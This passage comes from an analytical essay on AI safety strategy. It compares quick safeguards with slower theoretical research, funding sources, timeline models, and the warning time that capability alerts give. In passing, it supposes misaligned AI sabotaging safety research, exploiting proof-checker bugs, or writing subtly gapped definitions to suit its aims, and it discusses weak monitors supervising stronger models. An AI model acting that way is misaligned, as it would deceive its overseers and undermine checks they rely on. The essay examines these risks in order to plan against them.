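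Shah and colleagues write that the science needed for theoretical guarantees is "not yet there". They also doubt whether any mathematical theory could cover a system deployed in the world, with its open-ended range of people and circumstances, so more time might not be enough.

### Formal methods

A test shows what a system did on the inputs that somebody tried, whereas a formal proof covers every input. If f is a neural network, X the set of all inputs it might receive and U the set of forbidden outputs, a verifier has to prove that

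f(x) is not in U, for every x in X

It is impossible to test a language model on every input. There are about 10^470 possible prompts of just 100 word fragments drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. A proof must therefore cover huge sets of inputs at once, which gets much harder as the network grows. Shah and colleagues consider such proofs feasible only for small networks at present, though they think researchers might be able to verify parts of larger systems.

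One way round the difficulty is to separate finding a proof from checking it. Nora Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, doubts that anyone could write out a full proof that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps it stable. An AI system might instead search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. A barrier function is one type of certificate. It assigns a number B(s) to every state s of the grid, and it has to meet three conditions:

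- B(s) ≤ 0 for every state in which the grid might start.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B never increases as the grid moves from one state to the next.

The function's value starts at or below zero and never rises, so the grid can't reach an unsafe state. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the function, because a small, well-understood program can check the conditions.

The guarantee is still only as good as the mathematical model of the grid and the definition of "unsafe". Engineers can define an unsafe voltage quite easily, but nobody has a comparable definition of manipulating a user or sabotaging research, which a proof about a general-purpose AI model would need.

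Formal methods have a better record with ordinary software. In an American military research programme, verified components such as an operating system's core withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carries a crew. But Ammann notes that the effort of writing proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size.

### Work set aside for other reasons

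The plan includes interpretability research but leaves out its most ambitious form, which tries to work out from a neural network's weights alone what algorithm it runs. This is possible in principle because a network is a long series of matrix multiplications with a few other operations in between. Success could give very high confidence in a model. Researchers have mostly managed it only for small or toy models, and even there the results have been limited or mistaken in various ways. Shah and colleagues would be excited by progress but call the approach "extremely ambitious and unlikely to scale". They doubt whether it can work on large models at all, not just how long it would take.

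Shah and colleagues also defer some risks because there is too little evidence to plan for them. One is goal drift, in which a model's aims change as it learns during use. An ontological crisis could cause this if a model reasoned its way to new concepts while working on a task. They thought the models of early 2025 were much too weak at such reasoning. They cited a 2020 forecast that learning how to learn would remain a weakness of AI for a long time, and noted that current architectures sacrifice some capacity for long sequential reasoning so that pretraining can run in parallel on many chips. These judgements could go out of date quickly, and Shah and colleagues advise developers to keep measuring how well models reason in this way. Their plan does cover the related problem of goal misgeneralisation, where a model seems to pursue a different goal when it meets unfamiliar inputs, sometimes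 because developers were wrong about what it had learned.

Shah and colleagues defer the risks specific to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in general, because it would probably bring capabilities that nobody can list in advance. They expect AI systems to be doing the safety research by then, with each aligned generation helping to align the next. This would work only if developers had already trained an aligned model. Monitoring and access controls might stop a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe, but they wouldn't make it try its best at research, and sabotage in novel work might be hard to detect. The deferral therefore relies on the training methods, which are among the slowest parts of the plan to put in place.

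Starting early helps when research is slow, but the effort may be wasted if the risk is too speculative. Some slow research also addresses a speculative risk. Shah and colleagues want to wait for better evidence before they address goal drift, but agent foundations, the field that studies one of its possible causes, may need many years to produce anything usable. A developer that waited until models began to show the necessary ability would be starting the research when it already needed the results. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will rise gradually enough to give warning and that safety research will speed up alongside them. They don't show that this would leave enough time to develop a theory still at such an early stage.

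### How firm the exclusion is

Shah and colleagues give different reasons for the exclusion in different places. When they discuss timelines, they "leave more foundational explorations out of scope" because these might not be ready in time. Towards the end of the paper, they write that many areas, including agent foundations and the science of deep learning and generalisation, are typically "not yet mature enough that we are confident they will add value". They add that they would be keen to adopt such work "given sufficient evidence", but they don't specify what evidence would be sufficient.

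Maturity alone can't explain which research they leave out, because the plan also includes immature work, such as debate, that seems necessary for reducing risk. So they could leave out a field because it is slow, because they doubt that it is necessary, or because they doubt that it will work.

However, the plan seems likely to need some of the excluded work eventually. Shah and colleagues want developers to make a safety case for each system, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The most concrete arguments available today are that a model isn't capable of causing severe harm, or that the developer's safeguards would stop it if it tried. Shah and colleagues expect that these "will likely prove insufficient for highly capable AI systems". The possible replacements they list include mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour and evidence that its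 training gave it no incentive to pursue dangerous goals. The proofs would come from formal methods, and a better science of deep learning would make the evidence about training much stronger.

Shah and colleagues support slower research most clearly in the paper's discussion of its limitations. They defend quick measures as the right focus for "a frontier AI developer's mainline safety approach" and add that longer-term research is also worth investing in. This suggests that companies would prepare the quick measures and others would do the slower research. But Shah and colleagues don't say who should pay for that research or how its results would reach the companies.

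### Who pays for the slow work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did much of the early work on agent foundations, is no longer an obvious candidate. According to MIRI (2025), it focused mainly on technical research from 2000 until about 2022 and has since turned to raising the alarm about the race to superintelligence. MIRI (2024) described scaling back its research ambitions while it reconsidered its strategy in 2021 and 2022. The organisation is well funded. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and projected a median budget of $8 million for 2026. It then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, as it reported in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

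The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the most prominent public funder of formal methods. It has committed £59 million to the programme that Ammann directs, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its founders wanted to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. They hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI does.

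In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to fund a machine learning team. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than expected. He thought AI companies would soon develop many of the needed capabilities anyway, and that the programme had less time and needed to "make an impact sooner". ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs, and shifted its applications towards cybersecurity, where it is now spending £22 million on eight projects. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

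The programme still funds long-term theory, but its applications now focus on proofs about software and hardware, such as the code on Android devices, and much less on proofs about powerful AI models. This makes the programme a weaker substitute for the research that Shah and colleagues left out. The change also shows that short timelines can push a public funder towards quicker results for much the same reasons that they push a company.

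AISI's Alignment Project covers a wider range of research. It launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. In the first round, AISI funded 60 of more than 800 applications, with grants from £50,000 to £1 million. The funded projects range from learning theory to economics and cognitive science, so only part of the money goes to the three excluded fields. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims.

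AISI's *The Alignment Project* also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as backers. Google DeepMind isn't on the list, although one of its visiting researchers advises the project and the company has a separate research agreement with AISI. In February 2026 AISI said a second round would open that summer. It later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

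The Alignment Research Center, another non-profit focused on theory, received a two-year grant of $1.25 million in November 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* entry. The funder was Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. By 2026 the centre was expanding, according to Resolution.

Resolution has far more money than any of these non-profits. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and other members of the team that ran the Alignment Project. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving calls this its largest ever AI safety grant. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and plans to rely heavily on AI to speed up its research. For now, Coefficient Giving is its only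 funder, so a large share of the money for this kind of work depends on one organisation's judgement.

Resolution's founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly because they believe most safety research there has "collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. They also think researchers who join a company to pursue other ideas find it hard to resist more urgent work. The founders have an interest in saying this, since they are recruiting the same people, but their account fits the priorities that Shah and colleagues set out.

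The work is therefore partly divided, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for the research done outside them. Getting the results back into the companies is harder. According to Resolution, none of the existing theory non-profits has yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier. Outside researchers also need access to the most advanced models, which companies may be unwilling to share without strong security. Shah and colleagues would adopt slow research once it had shown its value, but much of the evidence for its value could come only from trials on models the companies control.

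## When is a quick, partial measure a better bet than slower, stronger research?

Shah and colleagues build a company's main plan from quick measures, but they don't calculate when these are a better choice than slower research that might reduce the risk more. A simple example with invented numbers can show what the choice depends on.

### A simple comparison

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects. One is a quick measure that would cut the risk of catastrophe by a share a. The other is slow research that has a probability q of succeeding and would then cut the risk by a larger share b. The research helps only if AGI arrives after it has matured. The probability of that is

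P = Pr(T > M)

where T is the date when AGI arrives and M is the date when the research is ready to use. On average, the slow research cuts the risk by q × b × P, so the quick measure is the better bet when

a > q × b × P

Suppose the quick measure has a benefit of a = 0.2, while the research has a q = 0.5 chance of success and a benefit of b = 0.6 if it succeeds. If P = 0.4, the research has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12, which is less than the quick measure's 0.2. The research becomes the better bet once P exceeds 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.6), or two thirds.

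With these numbers, the quick measure can be the right choice even for a funder who believes the research would probably be ready in time. At P = 0.6, the research is worth only 0.18, because it might fail even if it meets the deadline. But short timelines don't always favour the quick measure. If q were 0.8 and b 0.9, the research would be the better bet at any P above about 0.28.

### What the comparison leaves out

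Slow research can be worth funding even when quick measures are the better single choice, because few funders have to put all their money into one project and diminishing returns favour a mix. Suppose that quadrupling the spending on either kind of work only doubles its benefit. With P = 0.4, the best split would be about 74% for quick measures and 26% for slow research. That split would cut the risk by 0.23 on average, compared with 0.20 if quick measures got everything.

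That calculation adds the two benefits, which ignores overlap. If the measures work independently, the quick one removes 20% of the risk and successful research removes 60% of what remains, or another 48 percentage points. Together they cut the risk by 68%, not 80%. The research would add less if both measures tended to stop the same failures. If a funder knows that companies will build the quick measure anyway, the research is worth 0.5 × 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.096 to that funder, and the useful comparison is with whatever else the money could buy, not with a.

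The numbers also depend on who does the work. An engineer who knows a company's systems may be far better at building monitors than at proving theorems, while the opposite may be true of a mathematician. If a mathematician could achieve only half the usual benefit on the quick measure, *a* would be 0.1, and the slow research would be the better bet even at P = 0.4. Shah and colleagues seem to have this kind of division of labour in mind.

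The comparison is too generous to quick measures if they fail against stronger systems. A filter designed for today's models might do little against an AI that arrives in 15 years and works differently. Suppose the quick measure has its full effect if AGI comes early, but only a quarter of it if AGI comes after the research has matured. Its expected benefit is then

0.2 × (1 − P) + 0.05 × P

and the research wins once P exceeds about 0.44. Developers could avoid some of this loss by updating the measure for each new generation of models, as Shah and colleagues intend, but they would have to keep paying for the updates.

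The formula also measures only average benefit. A developer that relies on slow research has no protection if AGI comes early, whereas the quick measure gives some protection at any date. A developer that wants a plan for every plausible date might therefore reasonably choose the quick measure even when the research has a slightly higher average benefit.

### Spreading effort across arrival dates

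P reduces a whole forecast to one number. People who study existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, have looked more closely at how to divide effort among possible dates.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work aimed at AI that arrives within two decades with work aimed at AI that arrives in the five decades after that. Almost everyone at the time thought the later period was much more likely, but Cotton-Barratt argued that early arrival might still deserve as much attention because people would have had less time to work on it.

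The argument depends on how returns diminish. If nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done. An extra unit of work then adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that the problem will receive before people need the solution. If S is the problem of AI that comes soon and L the problem of AI that comes later, the relative value of extra work on them is

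v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, and n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates of each ratio, and the medians gave

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

Work on early arrival was therefore about three times as valuable, although early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

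This calculation counts only the direct effect of the work. Work done now can also attract people and money to a field, so Cotton-Barratt made a second calculation, assuming that effort on each problem grows exponentially from what people have already put in. The ratio of past work replaces the last two terms, and the result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the true value probably lay between the two results, and concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude.

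Each ratio was based on the guesses of five to eight people, who disagreed widely. Their estimates of r(L)/r(S) ran from 1.4 to 30. Using the 1.4 estimate, even the direct calculation would favour late arrival, by about 2 to 1. The probabilities have also changed since 2015. If early and late arrival were now equally likely and the other medians still held, both calculations would favour early arrival, by 15 to 1 for direct effects and 3 to 1 for growth.

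These figures compare dates, not kinds of research. For theoretical research, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project is more helpful, because it describes two effects that pull in opposite directions. The first is nearsightedness, which is a reason to wait. People who work on a distant threat may choose the wrong problem, or struggle with something that later tools would make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. The second effect, serial depth, favors starting early because deep research may need many stages, each of which has to be complete before the next can begin, and hiring more researchers at the end doesn't make up for the lost years.

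Slow research may need to start early even if AGI comes late, because some of it has serial depth, meaning that its steps must be done one after another. A theory that needs 15 years of successive steps won't be ready for AGI in 2045 if nobody starts on it until 2035. This weakens a common argument for doing quick work first, which is that quick work has to happen now in case AGI comes soon, while slow research can be done afterwards if AGI comes late. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others, and the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

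Ord has since argued for "broad timelines", which means planning for a wide range of dates instead of settling on an early or a late one. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation dramatically, is likely a decade away, with about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. On that estimate, a project that takes five years to produce results would lose only about a fifth of its expected value to the risk of being late. Ord wants governments to prepare more for early arrival, but suspects that people already in AI safety undervalue work that needs five years or more.

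The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that most people should focus on short timelines anyway. *Timelines to what*, a June 2026 newsletter post from Multiplier, condenses his reasons into two. If AGI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each of them matters more. The companies, methods and political leaders involved are also easier to predict.

Greenblatt also expects an earlier date, giving a 50% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research and development by March 2031. If the slow research in the example would take about five years to mature, then on Ord's forecast P would be about 0.8 and the research would be worth 0.24, more than the quick measure. On Greenblatt's forecast P would be closer to 0.5 and the research would be worth 0.15, less than the quick measure. The comparison is rough because they forecast different milestones, but it suggests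 that much of their disagreement is about dates.

Multiplier extends the argument by estimating when people will make the most important decisions about AI and how much someone working on the problem could influence those decisions. The shares of important decisions come from Greenblatt.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Relative leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
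| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The result depends mostly on the leverage figures. Without them, the years before 2029 would count for only 15%. The figures are also the weakest part of the estimate, because Multiplier adapted them from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question. Multiplier says they may be totally wrong.

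On this view, research aimed at long timelines has two disadvantages. Many more people will have joined the field by the time it matters, and the researchers have to guess what AI development will look like by then. This guesswork should be less of a problem for agent foundations, which studies idealised agents, than for research on one kind of neural network. If a new paradigm made today's safeguards obsolete, a general theory might be one of the few things that still applied.

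Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, disputes the idea that early dates should generally get priority. It considers the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, so Taylor and MacAskill each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover for each date. Both gave 2035 the highest value, with Taylor putting it 29% above 2027 and MacAskill 54% above.

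Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline should therefore concentrate on the 2027 timeline only if they could cut it there by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so little time. Taylor and MacAskill warn that they might have reached a different ranking with a slightly different method, or on a different day.

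Forethought supports this principle by listing detailed plans based on "shovel-ready techniques" among the most valuable work on short timelines. But it also suggests that if AI automates its own research early, progress afterwards will probably be faster. That would weaken the case for many quick measures, which use a weaker, trusted model to supervise a stronger one and will work less well if the gap between them grows quickly. In the example, *a* could therefore be lowest in the situation that makes quick measures necessary.

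However, Forethought expects the risk of takeover to be higher on shorter timelines, so reducing that risk by a given share would prevent more harm. If early arrival were twice as dangerous as late arrival, and a stayed at 0.2 throughout, the slow research would be the better bet only if P exceeded 0.8.

### Can unfinished research still help?

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that slow research is valuable even if AGI arrives before it matures, whereas the calculation so far gives it no value in that case. Once AI can do research, people will have to decide which problems to give it. Even a "hopelessly incomplete" agenda would let them ask for something definite rather than rely more on the AI's judgement. Nesov therefore wanted researchers to make as much partial progress as possible beforehand, particularly in clarifying confused concepts. The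 argument applies mainly to agent foundations, since interpretability and methods of controlling AI could plausibly be useful sooner.

The formula can include this. Let k be the share of its usual value that the slow research keeps if AGI arrives first. Its expected benefit becomes

q × b × (P + (1 − P) × k)

In a reply to Nesov on the forum LessWrong, Charbel-Raphaël agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory was probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines make such work about ten times less useful. With k = 0.1 and P = 0.4, the research in the example is worth 0.138 instead of 0.12, still well short of the quick measure's 0.2. The research would need to keep about 44% of its value when timelines are short to match the quick measure. Neither writer had measurements to support a value of k, so the example shows only how large k would have to be for Nesov's argument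 to change the decision.

Charbel-Raphaël mainly objected that, if AGI is a few years away or less, deep theory takes time away from monitoring, aligning existing models and policy. Nesov shows that unfinished theory has some value, but not that it has more value than that other work. A mistaken agenda could also mislead the AI researchers who inherited it, in which case k would be negative. Charbel-Raphaël suspected motivated reasoning too, since theorists would welcome a reason to carry on. That suspicion is a good reason to examine the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

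Other replies discussed who would put AI to work on these agendas. Nikola Jurkovic expected the leaders of AI companies to decide, and to ignore research they didn't respect. Jurkovic therefore thought theorists should build up their credibility now and leave projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes that work easy. johnswentworth disagreed, because outside researchers could use publicly available models without asking a company's leaders. Lucas Teixeira answered that once AI could do research, companies would keep most of their computing power for their own. Thane Ruthenis added that a company's private models might be only 90 days ahead of the public ones, but that 90 days could mean an enormous difference in ability if progress accelerated.

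Nesov's proposal also needs an AI that will do the research honestly. One commenter concluded from this that the most important things to prepare are a way to check the AI's work and some evidence that the approach could succeed. Formal proofs have an advantage here because a computer can check them.

### Is theoretical research still slow?

Estimates of M, the date when research will be ready, can evidently be badly wrong. When Nesov wrote in April 2025, AI that could take over theoretical research was still a prospect. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found, with the company's model Claude, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that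 allows a computer to check every step. At dinner the night before the announcement, someone had asked Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away.

AI had already proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof.

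AI has also sped up work closer to safety theory. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) reports that Resolution, an alignment theory non-profit, used AI agents to translate the resolution of singularities theorem into Lean. Resolution wants the theorem for studying how neural networks generalise. A researcher worked with agents on a detailed 112-page plan, then had another agent direct the work. The project took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in AI use, and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of a mathematical theory of learning. This supports johnswentworth's view for now, since an organisation outside the leading AI companies got the AI labour it needed.

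In both cases, though, people already knew what they wanted to prove. Mathematicians had had an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and Resolution's plan closely followed published work. Agent foundations still lacks the definitions needed for such exact statements.

Choosing definitions looks harder to automate than proving theorems, because no tool can check a definition the way the proof checker Lean checks a proof. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition of "unsafe behaviour", but not that the definition is a good one. An AI learning to prove theorems finds out at once whether each proof is valid, but a definition is usually judged by whether it leads to useful results, which may take people years to establish.

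How much AI speeds up a field therefore depends on how much of the work consists of proofs. dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, estimated a personal gain in productivity of about 50%, although AI could often do in minutes what used to take hours. It was still bad at other parts of the work. If AI makes a share f of a project s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

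1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI can do a third of a project's work, the project can't go more than 1.5 times faster, even if AI does that third instantly. If AI can do nine tenths, the limit is 10 times. Formal methods should be near the high end, since so much of the effort goes into writing proofs. The science of deep learning also needs experiments, and agent foundations probably gains least. These limits assume that people keep working the way they do now. dynomight thought mathematics could go much faster, with a person still involved, if mathematicians reorganised the work around AI.

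If proofs took little effort to produce, they could also help people choose definitions. A researcher could propose a definition of a safe goal, have AI work out its consequences, and drop it within days if one of them was absurd. AI may also learn to choose good definitions itself, and the results of late 2026 give little reason to rule that out.

People might still want to make the choice themselves. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) objects that asking what will happen to mathematics turns mathematicians into spectators, and argues that they should decide what happens. This argument is about who should choose, and it doesn't show that AI would choose badly. It applies more strongly to safety, because what counts as a safe outcome depends partly on what people want. An untrustworthy AI could also write a definition with a gap that suits its aims, and every proof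 based on that definition would still pass the check.

Nobody yet understands the Riemann proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Aaronson expects mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas. In the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), mathematicians object that AI companies are putting technical validity ahead of understanding.

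How much it matters for safety that people understand a result depends on how the result is used. A certificate for a power grid only has to pass its check, but a theory of what neural networks learn would be much less useful if nobody understood it, because engineers would have to understand its assumptions to tell whether a real training run satisfied them.

Safety researchers also have more reason than mathematicians to worry about the proof checker. Aaronson says past bugs in Lean allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining flaws. He saw no sign of this in the Riemann proof, which independent mathematicians confirmed with several checking programs. But a misaligned AI doing safety research might have a motive to cheat, so developers would need multiple, better checkers.

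If faster research raised P from 0.4 to 0.7, the slow research in the original example would be worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, narrowly beating the quick measure. But AI can also help engineers build and test quick measures, and if that raised a from 0.20 to 0.22, the quick measure would again be the better bet.

P could also fail to rise at all, because it depends on when AGI arrives as well as on when the research is ready. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year. If the research takes ten years and P is 0.4, that chance is about 9%. For P to reach 0.7, the research would have to take just under four years, or less than two if the same advances in AI doubled the yearly chance of AGI. If AI shortened the research time and the time until AGI by the same factor, P would stay at 0.4.

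Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that models able to make such leaps in mathematics will soon make them in AI research, and so timelines are short. Snider still thinks it lucky for safety that AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently across much of the real world. Companies were training their models for both, so nobody planned this order. It helps slow research only if somebody uses the interval to direct AI at safety theory. AI can already do much of the proving, so theorists' time is probably best spent working out which statements are worth proving, much as Nesov recommended.

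## How much warning will developers have, and is it enough?

The anytime approach works only if the warning time, W, is longer than the deployment lag, L, which is the time it takes to get a tested safeguard running:

W > L

A developer that has too little warning can gain time by delaying the model's release. If it is willing to delay by a period H, the condition becomes W + H > L. The company loses revenue during the delay, but the risk of public misuse doesn't increase as long as nobody else releases an equally dangerous model first. Delaying release doesn't help against a thief who copies the weights, or against a misaligned model that the company's own engineers already use. In those cases, the developer needs mitigations in place almost as soon as the model exists.

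### How early alerts work

Developers hope that capability tests will warn them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets critical capability levels, at which a model without further safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the critical level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm. Version 3.1, released in April, added lower levels, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but less than severe.

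The company tests each new frontier model before its first release to outsiders, and tests later versions if they seem meaningfully more capable. Testers try to give the model the tools and extra computation that users would probably add. Each critical level has a lower alert threshold, which should give the company warning if a model might cross the critical level before the next full assessment. The distance between the two is the safety buffer.

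When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If the model is far from the critical level, the company may adjust the threshold instead. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often.

Google DeepMind gives no figure for the buffer, in either test scores or months, so outsiders can't calculate W. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, is positive about the update overall but criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement, with limited external accountability.

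An alert also doesn't guarantee that safeguards will be ready when a model reaches the critical level. Google DeepMind writes that it can't always anticipate what future models will need, so it may choose the specific safeguards only when a model reaches that level. That is understandable, but if the company still has to build a safeguard then, it has used up its warning time and can only hold the model back.

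The first critical level for AI research gives a late warning by definition, because a model reaches it only once it has helped to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. By then, the same acceleration will have shortened the warning for every other danger. Some companies may be close to this point. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, estimates that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate (cited in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

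The continuity assumption doesn't provide a minimum warning time either. Shah and colleagues assume only that capability, C, rises smoothly with inputs, x, such as computation and research effort. Its pace over time is

dC/dt = dC/dx × dx/dt

Continuity limits how much AI capabilities improve for a given increase in inputs, but not how fast the inputs grow. A buffer that lasts two years at one rate of input growth might last two months at another.

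### Seven months of warning

METR describes a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that the model completes about half the time. Suppose that models become dangerous at a certain horizon, and that the alert fires at a fraction a of that length. If the horizon doubles every D months, the warning time is

W = D × log₂(1/a)

An alert triggered when a model's time horizon reaches a quarter of the dangerous length leaves two doublings. METR estimated in March 2025 that the horizon doubled about every seven months, which would give 14 months of warning. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), so the same alert would now give about seven months.

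| Alert fires at | Doublings left | Warning at 7 months per doubling | Warning at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 of the dangerous length | 1 | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| 1/4 | 2 | 14 months | 7.2 months |
| 1/32 | 5 | 35 months | 18 months |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | 70 months | 36 months |

An earlier update from 2026 had already shown the faster pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. METR's November estimate shows no slowdown yet, though the predicted period runs to the end of 2027.

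Seven months may not be enough. In a 2022 forum discussion about whether timelines matter to alignment researchers, one participant estimated that implementing the best alignment idea available at the time, running basic tests and deploying it would take about 18 months. With that lag, the alert in the example would have come four months too late at the old pace and would come almost 11 months too late now.

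The participant gave no breakdown of the 18 months and no past case to support it, so it is only a guess. It also refers to a new alignment method, not a filter that a company could add to a finished model. The participant thought timelines would affect researchers' choices only if there was a real chance of AGI within about 18 months. A critic replied that people who expected AGI that soon should try to shorten the lag, for example by paying engineers to build the best current idea into production models. This is close to the anytime principle, and it treats L as something developers can reduce.

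A company could also set the alert earlier. At the current pace, an 18-month lag requires an alert five doublings ahead, at 1/32 of the dangerous task length. If the danger began at tasks of 160 hours, about a month's work, the alert would fire at five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the Anthropic model that led METR's measurements in January 2026, at about five hours. The alert would therefore have fired by then, and the company would already be well into its 18 months.

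The measurements are also imprecise compared with these margins. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people's task times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model's true horizon were 2.3 times the measured one, the alert would come 1.2 doublings late, which would use up more than four of the seven months.

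A single release can also use up much of the buffer. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, 2.4 times that of Opus 4.5. If one model fell just short of the alert threshold and the next improved by that much, the new model would be at 60% of the dangerous length when it triggered the alert, with less than three months left. Cotra warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, almost twice the buffer in the example.

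Forecasts could give earlier warning than tests, but they are uncertain too. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March, Cotra thought this much too conservative. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, but it used a new and harder set of tasks, so it is hard to tell whether Cotra was closer to the truth in January or in March.

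In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that such benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if dangerous tasks are as messy as real research, developers might have about 18 months more than the benchmarks suggest. But some dangerous tasks are probably more like benchmarks. Someone breaking into a computer network, for example, has a clear goal and can usually tell whether an attempt has worked.

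### How quickly one capability arrived

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take people 20 hours.

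A newer version of the model did better within weeks. In May, the journalist Kumail Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version had also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. According to The Decoder, the improvement was so large that it had become uncertain whether reliable forecasting was possible.

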